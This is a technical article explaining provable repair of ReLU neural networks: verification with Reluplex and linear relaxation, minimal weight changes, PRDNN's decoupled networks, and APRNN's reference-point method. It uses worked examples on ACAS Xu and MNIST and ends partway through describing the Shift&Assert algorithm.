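# Provable Repair of Neural Networks: Keeping the Architecture and Synthesising Patches with a Verifier

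## What it means to repair a neural network

Repairing a neural network means correcting a trained network that gives wrong outputs on known inputs, without retraining it from the start. The repair changes some of the network's parameters or adds a small piece to it. Provable repair also provides a mathematical proof that the corrected network behaves as required on every input the requirement covers, even if there are infinitely many. The subject grew out of neural network verification, which searches for such errors or tries to prove there are none. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gave provable repair its name.

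Verification found one of these errors in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from an intruder. Its developers had stored the correct advice in a table of more than 2 GB. The table's size worried people who certify avionics hardware, so the developers tried a set of small neural networks that needs less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked a prototype of these networks against ten requirements. One requirement was that if the last advice was "weak left" and the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation, the network may advise only "clear of conflict" or "weak left". *Reluplex* found an input on which the network violated this requirement and contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

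*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives a more everyday example, in which an image classifier mistakes a handwritten "7" under artificial fog for a "5". Correcting that one image is easy, but the repaired network should also still classify a clean "2" correctly. Ideally, it should also stop mistaking a foggy "9" for an "8", even though that "9" wasn't on the list of faults.

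### Layers, activation patterns and linear regions

The networks here are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a list of biases and passes every result through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. The architecture consists of the layers, the connections between them and the activation functions.

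Tao and colleagues use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, three hidden neurons a, b and c, and one output y:

a = ReLU(−x),  b = ReLU(x − 2),  c = ReLU(0.5x)

y = 0.5a − 0.5b + c − 0.5

For x = 4 the neurons receive −4, 2 and 2, pass on 0, 2 and 2, and the output is 0.5. Neuron a is off here and the other two are on. A record of this kind, of which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input, is an activation pattern. All inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, because once the on-off choices are settled every ReLU is either the identity or zero and the whole network collapses into one linear function. This network has three such regions:

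| Input | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | a | −0.5x − 0.5 |
| x from 0 to 2 | c | 0.5x − 0.5 |
| x above 2 | b and c | 0.5 |

Larger ReLU networks have the same structure, but with more dimensions and many more regions. Changing one weight can both tilt the linear function inside a region and move the region's border, which causes much of the difficulty of repair.

### Properties, and what counts as a repair

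A property consists of a set of inputs X and a list of linear constraints on the output. A network f satisfies it if

for every x in X and every constraint (c, d) in the list:  c·f(x) + d ≥ 0.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and takes X to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. "The network classifies this picture as a 7" becomes nine constraints, one for each other digit, requiring the score for "7" to be at least as high as that digit's score. If X contains all pictures within a small distance of a given one, the same nine constraints express robustness against small disturbances. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) restricts verification to linear constraints on the grounds that many properties of interest, including this kind of robustness,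 fit the form.

The collision-avoidance requirement above, which the literature calls property 8, allows either of two advisories, so it can't be written as a list of constraints that must all hold. Sotoudeh and Thakur had to strengthen it before they could use a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. At each point, they required the repaired network to give whichever of the two permitted advisories the faulty network already ranked higher. A network that meets this stronger requirement also meets property 8, but the converse is not true, so a method could report that no repair exists even when some repair would satisfy property 8.

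A property can also be wrong, and a repair method cannot detect this because it takes the property as given. Property 2 of the same set requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Tao and colleagues still include property 2 among the five they impose on their repaired network.

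Pointwise repair deals with a finite list of inputs, while region repair deals with infinitely many. The small network above shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the property requires an output between −0.1 and 0.1 for all x from −1 to 1. The output is exactly 0 at both end points, so checking only those would miss the violation at x = 0, where the output is −0.5. This can happen because the interval crosses the border between two linear regions, where the function has a kink.

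There are two ways to describe a bounded region with flat sides. A V-polytope lists the corner points, and the region is everything between them. This suits images. A clean digit and its foggy copy are the two corners of a line segment, and the points between them are the same digit with intermediate amounts of fog. The H-representation lists inequalities instead. This suits the input region of property 8, which covers an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, with limits on its distance, angle and heading and on the speeds of both aircraft. Ten inequalities describe this five-dimensional box, whereas listing its corners takes 32 points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that converts an arbitrary polytope from one form to the other, so which form a method accepts matters in practice.

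Given a network N and a property it violates, provable repair means finding a network N′ that satisfies the property. The repair is architecture-preserving if N′ differs from N only in its weights and biases. A method is sound if every repair it returns satisfies the property, and complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always reports failure is sound. A lookup table that stores the right answers for the faulty inputs and overrides the network only on those inputs is also sound. Tao and colleagues built such a table for comparison, but it does not correct the network's mistakes on inputs outside the table, such as a new foggy "9".

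Researchers also measure a repair's effects beyond the property itself, using drawdown and generalization. Each measure needs a test set that shares no inputs with the repair. The drawdown set S represents what the network had already learned, and the generalization set G contains inputs similar to the repaired ones.

drawdown = accuracy(N, S) − accuracy(N′, S)

generalization = accuracy(N′, G) − accuracy(N, G)

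A repair should have low drawdown and high generalization. The lookup table has zero drawdown but also zero generalization. Unlike the property itself, both measures are averages over a sample, so a good score doesn't prove anything about any particular input.

### The benchmarks

The ACAS Xu prototype consists of 45 networks, one for every combination of five previous advisories and nine times until loss of vertical separation. The two numbers in a network's label give its advisory and time, so N2,9, which violates property 8, is the network for the second advisory (weak left) and the ninth time (100 seconds). Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and five outputs that score "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, which is the opposite of the usual convention. The properties keep the numbers that Katz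 and colleagues gave them. Some cover a tiny part of the input space and others a large part, and a few apply to a single network.

The image benchmarks are corrupted versions of well-known datasets. MNIST-C applies corruptions such as fog to the 784-pixel handwritten digits of MNIST. Before Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it, one small classifier read 96.5% of clean test digits correctly but only 19.5% of foggy ones. ImageNet-C corrupts photographs from the ImageNet validation set at five levels of severity. The networks in these tests vary widely in size. N2,9 has 13,350 parameters, while the larger of the two ImageNet networks in Tao and colleagues' experiments has 143.7 million, though on ImageNet they repaired only fifty photographs at a time and no regions.

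### Why retraining gives no proof

The obvious way to fix a network's failures is to add them, with the right answers, to the training data and retrain. For a large network this can take days or weeks, and the original data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning avoids both problems by continuing training on the failures alone. Both methods use gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error on a finite set of examples. This does not guarantee zero error on each example, let alone on the inputs between them.

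This matters less for a finite list, because one can check the new network on every item. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on up to 752 photographs of a kind that such networks commonly misclassify. The fine-tuned network classified all of them correctly, but with a drawdown of between 8 and 15 percentage points.

Fine-tuning had mixed results on regions. In the same paper, N2,9 was fine-tuned on points sampled from ten two-dimensional slices through the input region of property 8. The network was wrong on 3 of the sampled points before fine-tuning and on 181 after 1,000 rounds, which took 78 minutes. Outside the sample, fine-tuning corrected all but 216 of 5,466 known violations, but it also broke 650 of 5,466 other points that the network used to get right, a drawdown of 11.9%.

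Fine-tuning can also work very well. On fifty of the clean-to-foggy line segments described above, with a step size (learning rate) of 0.01, it took under a second and raised accuracy on foggy digits by 55.8 points, compared with 44.5 for the paper's provable method, with a drawdown of 4.7 points. With a step size of 0.05, the resulting network was barely better than guessing. Even the successful run gives no guarantee about the unsampled points on those fifty lines. When a run fails, gradient descent cannot show whether no repair exists or a different step size would have found one.

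Nothing prevents an engineer from fine-tuning first and asking for a proof afterwards. That takes a verifier.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier takes a network and a property and looks for a counterexample, an input in X on which the network breaks one of the constraints. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds one or proves that none exists, while an incomplete verifier may stop without doing either.

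Reluplex, the program of Katz and colleagues, is of the complete kind. It treats the network as a system of linear equations with ReLU conditions attached. At first it lets the ReLU conditions fail and solves the linear part with the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Then it mends the broken ReLU conditions one by one. Only when the same neuron has needed mending five times does it split the problem into two cases, neuron on and neuron off. In the worst case n neurons still mean 2ⁿ cases, and the authors prove the problem NP-complete, so no verifier is likely to escape this entirely. For 300 neurons 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The search on property 8 needed 116,697 splits and a little over eleven hours, which is slow for a network this small but nowhere near the worst case. (The program computes in floating point, and its authors concede that rounding costs it a strict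 guarantee of soundness.)

Ma and colleagues put the reach of solver-based complete verifiers at hundreds of neurons and that of incomplete ones at around 100,000. Many incomplete verifiers, including auto-LiRPA, which Ma and colleagues use as their example, rest on linear relaxation: they enclose the network's output between two linear functions that hold over the whole region. The only obstacle is a ReLU that can be either on or off. If its input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, then

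k·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  for any k from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph. For inputs x from −1 to 3, neuron b of the small network receives z = x − 2, which ranges over [−3, 1], so the upper line is (z + 3)/4. At z = 0 the true value is 0 and the line gives 0.75, so the relaxation's error there is 0.75.

Now suppose the property is y ≤ 0.6 on the same interval. It holds, since the largest output is 0.5. To bound y from above, a verifier replaces a and c by their upper lines and b, which enters with a minus sign, by its lower line k(x − 2). This leaves

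y ≤ 0.25 + k + (0.25 − 0.5k)x.

The best choice is k = 0.5, which gives y ≤ 0.75. This bound is correct but too loose for the verifier to prove the property, even though the property is true. Splitting the interval at x = 1 and relaxing each half separately gives tighter bounds. From −1 to 1, neuron b is always off, and the bound drops to 0. From 1 to 3, neuron a is always off and c is always on, so only b remains uncertain, and k = 1 gives a bound of 0.5. The verifier can now prove the property on both halves. Smaller regions leave fewer neurons undecided, so splitting a region makes the bounds more precise but leaves more pieces to check.

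Verification checks a network whose weights are fixed. In repair the weights are unknown, and finding them exactly is NP-hard even if only one layer may change. Existing methods take three approaches. The first solves for the new weights as an optimisation problem, restricting what may change so that the constraints become linear. The second repeatedly adjusts the weights, submits the result to a verifier, and uses the counterexamples or the unproved parts of the region to choose the next adjustment. The third keeps every original weight but changes the architecture by attaching patch modules, small networks that correct the output on the faulty inputs.

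## Solving for the smallest weight change

A faulty network usually gets most inputs right, so a natural aim is to correct its known errors while changing its weights as little as possible. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) states the general problem:

minimise J(θ)  subject to  the network with parameters θ satisfying the property at every x in X.

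J measures what the repair should preserve. It can be the training loss or the distance between the new and old parameters. The distance can be computed without training data. Common choices are the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes of all weights, and the L∞ norm, which takes the largest single change.

An exact method also returns either the smallest repair or a proof that the space it searched contains none, whereas a failed run of fine-tuning does not show whether a repair exists. If the method proves there is none, the engineer knows to try a different layer rather than a different learning rate.

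A small weight change should be less likely to disturb inputs the network already handles correctly, but this is only a rule of thumb. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 relabels a point, and warns that such a small change can still move a network far from its original performance. The paper proposes minimising the original training loss instead, which again requires the original data.

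### Why the direct problem is intractable

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, show the difficulty on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. On the input (3, 4) it computes

hidden 1 = ReLU(1·3 − 2·4) = 0,  hidden 2 = ReLU(2·3 − 1·4) = 2

output 1 = hidden 1 − hidden 2 = −2,  output 2 = hidden 2 − hidden 1 = 2

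The higher score wins, so the label is 2. Suppose it should be 1. Adding an unknown change, w₁ to w₈, to each of the eight weights turns the first output into

(1 + w₅)·ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₃)) + (−1 + w₇)·ReLU(3(2 + w₂) + 4(−1 + w₄)).

Changes in the output layer now multiply changes in the hidden layer, as in w₇·w₂, and a deeper network produces longer products. Each ReLU also adds a case split, because the new weights could leave that neuron on or off.

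Products of weights make the problem hard even without ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers networks with no ReLUs, which are easy to verify, and lets their weights vary within tiny intervals. It proves that deciding whether some choice of weights produces a required output is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The construction fixes the input, so the result also applies to pointwise repair of a single input. The proof relies on weights that appear in two places, as in convolutional layers, and the case without shared weights remains open.

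Region repair also requires the new weights to work for every input. Wurm shows that the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level above NP, if the new weights come from a finite grid. If they vary continuously, it is in ∃∀ℝ, the corresponding class over the real numbers. Both results are upper bounds, and Wurm conjectures that repair is as hard as these classes allow.

Letting the solver change only a few weights doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose which ones. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes an algorithm that has a solver try each weight alone, then each pair, and so on. The collision-avoidance network N2,9 has 13,350 parameters, which make 89 million pairs. The paper suggests searching only the last layer as one shortcut.

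### Turning repair into verification

Goldberger and colleagues likewise restrict the change to one layer, though it can be any layer. For a given input, everything before that layer keeps its old value and everything after it keeps its old weights, so no two unknowns multiply. If only the hidden layer of the example may change, the first output on (3, 4) becomes

ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) − ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

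and the second output is its negative. This is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the weight changes w₁ to w₄. A verifier can therefore answer the question "is there an input with every wᵢ between −δ and δ for which output 1 is at least output 2?" Any input it finds is a repair. A binary search over δ then locates the smallest repair, up to a small tolerance. In this example the answer switches from no to yes at δ = 2/7: lowering both weights into the second hidden neuron by 2/7 turns it off, and the two scores tie at 0. (In practice one would demand a small margin to avoid the tie.)

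With several inputs to repair, the verifier receives one copy of this network per input, and its running time can grow exponentially with the total size. Changing only the output layer is much easier because no ReLU follows it, so a linear program can find the smallest L∞ change. In the example that change is 1, three and a half times what the hidden layer needs, so the easiest layer to solve may not need the smallest change. Sotoudeh and Thakur also use a linear program for the L1 norm, with a standard encoding that adds variables to handle the absolute values. Goldberger and colleagues had thought that the absolute values ruled this out. For a single input and some simple architectures, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives closed-form expressions for the smallest one-layer change that alters the label, so no search is needed.

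The reduction shows that single-layer pointwise repair is no harder than verification, which is NP-complete. Sotoudeh and Thakur also call repair NP-hard and cite Goldberger and colleagues, whose paper proves only the reduction to verification. A short construction gives the reverse reduction. If a network receives the single input 1 and its first-layer biases are zero, each first-layer neuron outputs its own weight, as long as the weight isn't negative, so choosing the weights means choosing an input for the remaining layers. A fast method for repairing the first layer on this input would therefore also find counterexamples in the rest of the network quickly.

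### What the smallest change did to accuracy

Goldberger and colleagues first tried the method on watermarks. The owner of a network trains it to give unusual labels to these secret inputs, so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. Removing a watermark means finding the smallest weight change that alters its label, which is the same problem as repair. The network classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy and had one hidden layer of 150 neurons and 100 watermarks. The method could change only the 1,500 weights of the output layer.

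| Watermarks removed | Norm minimised | Average size of change | Average accuracy afterwards | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L∞ | 0.34 | 87% | 86% |
| 1 | L1 | 27.95 | 94% | 56% |
| 5 | L∞ | 0.79 | 59% | 47% |
| 5 | L1 | 118.09 | 86% | 51% |
| 100 | L∞ | 2.18 | 5% | 5% |

On the plotted watermark, the L∞ solution altered almost every weight a little, while the L1 solution put the whole change into one weight. Each change was the smallest possible in its norm, but some still ruined the classifier. Watermarks are a harsh test because the owner trains them in on purpose and removing them fixes nothing. Even so, the results suggest that the smallest change in the weights doesn't always produce the smallest change in behaviour.

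In the second experiment, Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair the faulty collision-avoidance network over a whole region. They computed the smallest repair for one known counterexample, then used a verifier to check whether the property now held throughout the region. If it didn't, they added the new counterexample to the list of points to fix and solved again from the original network. If this loop ends, its result is the smallest repair for the whole region, because any repair of the region must also fix every point on the list. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third modification.

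### Changing more than one layer

Restricting the change to one layer can rule out smaller repairs. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy network that scores its two labels 11 and −11, when the second score should be higher by at least 0.1. The smallest single-layer repair changes one output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. But most of the 11 comes from an early weight of 0.01, whose effect later layers multiply by 1,000. Setting that weight to 0 changes the network by only 0.01 and lowers the first score to 1. Changing an output weight from −1 to 1.1 then raises the second score to 1.1, for a total change of 2.11.

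The repair tool 3M-DNN cuts the network into two (or more) parts at chosen layers. It proposes new values for the neurons at the cut and then solves two single-layer problems, one to make the front part produce those values and one to make the back part turn them into the right answer. Neither problem contains a product of unknowns, but the search for good values at the cut is heuristic and the space of possible values is infinite. The method is sound if its single-layer solver is, but it is incomplete and can't guarantee that its repair is the smallest.

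Changing two layers instead of one helped very little. Across 2,000 repairs of a single MNIST image, the average L∞ change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and accuracy was 93.97% with two and 93.94% with one. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer. One attempt to change three layers produced a much larger change, 0.25. On this evidence, allowing more layers wasn't worth giving up the guarantee.

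### PRDNN and the decoupled network

Restricting repair to one layer removes the products but leaves the ReLU case splits. Sotoudeh and Thakur removed those too, by changing the kind of network they repair. One of their examples, on inputs from 0 to 2, amounts to

p = ReLU(x),  q = ReLU(x − 1),  y = q − p.

Neuron q turns on at x = 1. Raising its weight on x from 1 to 2 changes the output's slope wherever q is on, and also moves the border of the linear region from x = 1 to x = 0.5, because 2x − 1 is positive when x is above 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this "coupling". As a result, the output on a fixed input isn't a linear function of the weight, because it has a kink at the weight where the border passes over that input.

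The repair method PRDNN starts by making two copies of the network, called the activation channel and the value channel. The activation channel runs normally and records which neurons are on. The value channel computes the output. Each of its neurons passes its input through unchanged if its counterpart in the activation channel is on, and outputs 0 if the counterpart is off. As long as both channels have the same weights, this decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

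The repair edits one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel alone. The on-off choices for a given input x therefore stay the same whatever the edit. Every other step in the value channel is a multiplication by known numbers, and the unknown change Δ enters only once, so

N′(x) = N(x) + J·Δ,

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to that layer's weights. In most settings such a formula is an approximation for small changes, but here it is exact for changes of any size. Substituting it into the property gives linear constraints on Δ.

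In the example, suppose the output at x = 0.5 must lie between −1 and −0.8 and the output at x = 1.5 between −0.2 and 0. The current outputs are −0.5 and −1. Write Δp and Δq for the changes to the two neurons' weights on x, and Δb for the change to q's bias. The constraints are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δp ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δp + 1.5Δq + Δb ≤ 0

and the solution with the smallest L1 norm is Δp = 0.6, Δq ≈ 1.13 and Δb = 0, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

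Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if the linear program has a solution, solving it gives the smallest change to that layer of the value channel that makes the network satisfy the specification. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer can work. The program has one column per weight in the layer and one row per constraint, so it can be solved in polynomial time. Pointwise repair also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh, in which case the value neuron uses the tangent line at its counterpart's input.

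The formula is exact only with the decoupling. *WARP* (2026) repairs Transformers, the architecture behind language models. It keeps a single copy of the weights and linearises the effect of changing one layer near the output, so the formula is only an approximation. *WARP* therefore solves a quadratic program repeatedly and bases each sample's guarantee on the resulting margin.

### From points to regions

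The borders between linear regions depend only on the activation channel, so a repair cannot move them. If the activation functions are piecewise linear, PRDNN can use this to turn region repair into pointwise repair. It cuts each input region along the borders and lists the corners of the pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. The repaired network is still linear on every piece, so all its outputs on a piece meet the linear constraints if the outputs at the corners do.

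Suppose the output in the example must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at 1 cuts this interval in two, so the key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The point 1 counts twice, once with q off and once with q on, because the repaired function may jump there. The smallest repair is Δp = −0.2.

The running time is polynomial in the number of key points, but a region can contain exponentially many pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur could enumerate the pieces along lines in large networks and on two-dimensional polygons in networks the size of ACAS Xu, so they repaired N2,9 on ten flat slices through the five-dimensional box of property 8 rather than on the whole box. They handled over 150,000 key points in under thirty seconds and contrast this with the three points that Goldberger and colleagues repaired in several days. The comparison is a little unfair because the older method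 was trying to verify the whole box when Goldberger and colleagues stopped it, while PRDNN's proof covers only the slices.

### Why the result is not an ordinary network

A single neuron shows how a decoupled network differs from an ordinary ReLU network. With input 1 and weight 1, the neuron is on and outputs 1. If the weight changes to −1, an ordinary ReLU neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. In the decoupled network, the activation channel keeps the old weight, so the neuron stays on and the value neuron passes its input through, giving −1. A ReLU can't output a negative number. The decoupled network can also be discontinuous, whereas a ReLU network is always continuous. After the pointwise repair above, the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1.

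Copying the edited weights back into an ordinary network would therefore void the proof, unless the edit is to a final layer with no activation function, where there is no later ReLU for it to affect. The N2,9 repair was of this kind, because the linear program had a solution only for the last layer, so its new weights could go straight back into the original architecture. Otherwise, the user has to keep both channels, which takes some extra computation, and needs software that can run them. Refaeli and Katz stress that their own repairs, by contrast, are standard networks that work with existing tools.

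Decoupling also limits what a failed repair proves. If a neuron has input 1 and weight −1 but must output 1, raising the weight to 1 fixes it in an ordinary network. In the decoupled network, the activation channel keeps the neuron off, so its output is 0 whatever its weight in the value channel, and the linear program has no solution. This failure shows only that no edit to that layer of the value channel works. Changing the same layer of the ordinary network might still work. Tao and colleagues later designed APRNN to keep the linear program while returning an ordinary network.

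## Repairing regions by linear programming without changing the architecture

PRDNN makes its linear program exact by keeping two copies of the weights. APRNN, which Tao and colleagues published at the programming-languages conference PLDI in June 2023, keeps only one. It fixes in advance which neurons should be on and off for each input under repair, and allows only weight changes that produce this pattern. Under this restriction, the output is a linear function of the unknown weights, and every solution is an ordinary network with the original architecture. APRNN can also repair a whole polytope from its corners, without enumerating the linear regions inside it.

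### A linear formula that implies the property

Tao and colleagues explain the method on the small network from the first section, which they call N1:

a = ReLU(−x),  b = ReLU(x − 2),  c = ReLU(0.5x)

y = 0.5a − 0.5b + c − 0.5

Suppose the output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and at x = −0.5. N1 gives 0.25 and −0.25, so it is wrong at both. The repair may change the hidden layer's weights and biases and the output bias. Let w_a and β_a be neuron a's new weight and bias (likewise for b and c), and let β be the new output bias. At x = −1.5, neuron a receives −1.5w_a + β_a, and the unknowns determine whether it passes this number on or outputs 0. The same is true of b and c, so the exact formula for the output has eight cases.

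APRNN keeps one of the eight. In N1, the input −1.5 turns a on and leaves b and c off, so APRNN requires the new weights to do the same:

−1.5w_a + β_a ≥ 0,  −1.5w_b + β_b < 0,  −1.5w_c + β_c < 0.

Under these conditions b and c contribute nothing, and the output is exactly

0.5(−1.5w_a + β_a) + β = −0.75w_a + 0.5β_a + β.

Adding the requirement that this expression lie between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a linear formula for x = −1.5. The input −0.5 has the same pattern and gives a similar formula, with output −0.25w_a + 0.5β_a + β. Any weights that satisfy both formulas repair both points. The formulas exclude weights that turn b on at −1.5, though such weights might also repair both points, so the formulas imply the specification but aren't equivalent to it. Using this stronger condition lets APRNN solve a linear program instead of the exact problem, which is NP-hard.

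The solver then looks for a small change that satisfies the formulas. In the resulting network, N2, w_a changes from −1 to −0.4 and β from −0.5 to −0.2, which brings the two outputs to exactly 0.1 and −0.1.

APRNN imposes an activation pattern only on the inputs under repair, whereas PRDNN freezes the pattern of every possible input. For all other inputs, APRNN's neurons may switch on or off, and the borders between linear regions may move.

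### Why later biases can vary as well

PRDNN and the method of Goldberger and colleagues avoid products of unknowns by changing a single layer. In one linear program, APRNN can change the weights and biases of one layer k, as well as the biases of every later layer.

Layer k multiplies its unknown weights by numbers computed by the unchanged earlier layers, then adds unknown biases, so the result is linear in the unknowns. Each neuron either keeps its expression or replaces it with 0, depending on the chosen pattern. The next layer multiplies these expressions by its old weights and adds its own unknown biases, so its result is also linear. The same holds for every later layer, including the output.

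Changing the weights of a second layer would reintroduce products of unknowns, and so would changing biases before layer k, because layer k's unknown weights would multiply them.

The extra biases can make a repair smaller. If only the hidden layer can change, the smallest repair of the two points (by the L1 norm) changes w_a by 0.6 and β_a by 0.6, a total of 1.2. In N2, w_a changes by 0.6 and the output bias by 0.3, a total of 0.9. Tao and colleagues report that this freedom also improves repairs in practice.

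### Conditional activation functions and the reference point

APRNN chooses the pattern by running an input, called the reference point, through the network with the current weights. At each neuron, this gives a reference value r, while the input under repair gives a linear expression z in the unknown weights. A conditional activation function takes r and z and returns an output expression and a condition that the new weights must satisfy for this expression to be correct.

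For ReLU, the function selects whichever of the two linear pieces contains r. Tao and colleagues also define such a function for Hardswish, an activation function used in some image networks. Hardswish(z) is 0 for z ≤ −3, z for z ≥ 3, and z(z + 3)/6 in between.

| Activation function | Reference value | Condition on z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | r ≥ 0 | z ≥ 0 | z |
| ReLU | r < 0 | z < 0 | 0 |
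| Hardswish | r ≥ 0 | z ≥ 3 | z |
| Hardswish | r < 0 | z ≤ −3 | 0 |

At the reference point −1.5, the three hidden neurons of N1 have reference values 1.5, −3.5 and −0.75, which give the conditions used above.

A conditional activation function must meet three requirements. Its output must equal the true activation whenever the condition holds. If z is linear in the unknowns, the output and the condition must be linear too. Finally, if several inputs share a reference point and all satisfy their conditions, the activation function must be linear on all points between them. ReLU meets the last requirement because an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative and an average of negative numbers is negative, so the points in between stay on the same linear piece.

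The reference point doesn't have to be one of the inputs under repair. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur extend the method to constraints on a network's gradients and restate the original construction more plainly. They call the choice of reference values arbitrary and use the original network's values by default. They also relax the condition for an off neuron from z < 0 to z ≤ 0, which is harmless because both pieces of a ReLU give 0 at z = 0. This matters when a border passes exactly through a corner, as it does in the next example.

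### Correct corners are not enough

N2 satisfies the limits everywhere between −1.5 and −0.5, although the property covered only two points. The whole interval lies in one linear region, so meeting the limits at both ends guarantees that they hold in between.

A second interval adds the requirement that the output lie between 0 and 0.4 for all x from 1.5 to 3. N1 outputs 0.25 at x = 1.5, which is fine, and 0.5 at x = 3, which is too high. Repairing only the four end points of the two intervals yields N3, which outputs about 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, but 0.532 at x = 2, which is above the limit.

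Repairing the corners made this interval worse. N1 exceeds the limit from x = 1.8 to x = 3, by at most 0.1, while N3 exceeds it from about x = 1.64 to just below x = 3, by up to 0.132. The linear program checked only the two ends of the interval, but neuron b turns on between them, at x = 2, so the function rises to a peak there and then falls.

Tao and colleagues call a network locally linear on a polytope if a single linear function gives its output on the whole polytope. N1 is locally linear on the interval from −1.5 to −0.5 but not on the interval from 1.5 to 3. Where a network is locally linear, repairing the corners with the method above is enough. For the other polytopes, APRNN first changes the weights until the network is locally linear there.

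### Moving the kink out of the interval

With 1.5 as the reference point for the right-hand interval, c should be on and a and b off at both ends. N1 breaks only one of these conditions, because neuron b is on at x = 3, where it receives 3 − 2 = 1. Lowering both its weight and its bias by t changes this to

3(1 − t) + (−2 − t) = 1 − 4t,

which reaches 0 at t = 0.25. The shifted network, N4, has exactly this weight and bias, 0.75 and −2.25. Neuron b now turns on at x = 3 instead of x = 2, so the kink sits at the end of the interval and the function is linear from 1.5 to 3. N4 also lowers c's weight from 0.5 to 1/3, which keeps the output at x = 3 at its old value of 0.5.

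N4 still violates the property, but its kinks are now out of the way. The final step changes only the output layer. Write u_a and u_c for the new output weights of a and c. Neuron b is off or at 0 at all four end points and drops out, which leaves

−0.1 ≤ 1.5u_a + β ≤ 0.1  at x = −1.5

−0.1 ≤ 0.5u_a + β ≤ 0.1  at x = −0.5

0 ≤ 0.5u_c + β ≤ 0.4  at x = 1.5

0 ≤ u_c + β ≤ 0.4  at x = 3.

The solution u_a = 0.2, u_c = 0.6 and β = −0.2 gives N5. On the left interval, N5 computes −0.2x − 0.2, which falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and on the right it computes 0.2x − 0.2, which rises from 0.1 to 0.4. N5 therefore satisfies the property throughout both intervals.

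| Network | Inputs to a, b and c | Output layer | y(−1.5) | y(−0.5) | y(1.5) | y(2) | y(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | −x, x − 2, 0.5x | 0.5a − 0.5b + c − 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N2 | −0.4x, x − 2, 0.5x | 0.5a − 0.5b + c − 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| N3 | −0.4x, x − 2, 0.366x | 0.5a − 0.5b + c − 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| N4 | −x, 0.75x − 2.25, 0.333x | 0.5a − 0.5b + c − 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
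| N5 | −x, 0.75x − 2.25, 0.333x | 0.2a − 0.5b + 0.6c − 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The row for N2 also shows a side effect. The specification covered only negative inputs, but the new output bias raised the output by 0.3 for every positive input too.

The choice of reference point affects how far the weights must move. With 3 as the reference point, b would have to be on throughout the interval. Raising its weight and bias by 0.2 each would be enough, since 1.2·1.5 − 1.8 = 0, and the kink would move to x = 1.5 instead. These changes are slightly smaller than those in N4. APRNN has no rule for finding the best reference point and only needs a fixed procedure that assigns one to each polytope.

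### Shift&Assert and VPolytopeRepair

The algorithm consists of one routine, Shift&Assert, which an outer loop called VPolytopeRepair runs several times. Shift&Assert receives a network, a list of polytopes, the output constraints and the number k of the first layer it may change. The layers before k must already be locally linear on every polytope. The routine then does the following:

1. It runs every corner through the unchanged layers before k, which gives ordinary numbers.
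2. It chooses a reference point for each polytope and runs it through the remaining layers with their current weights.
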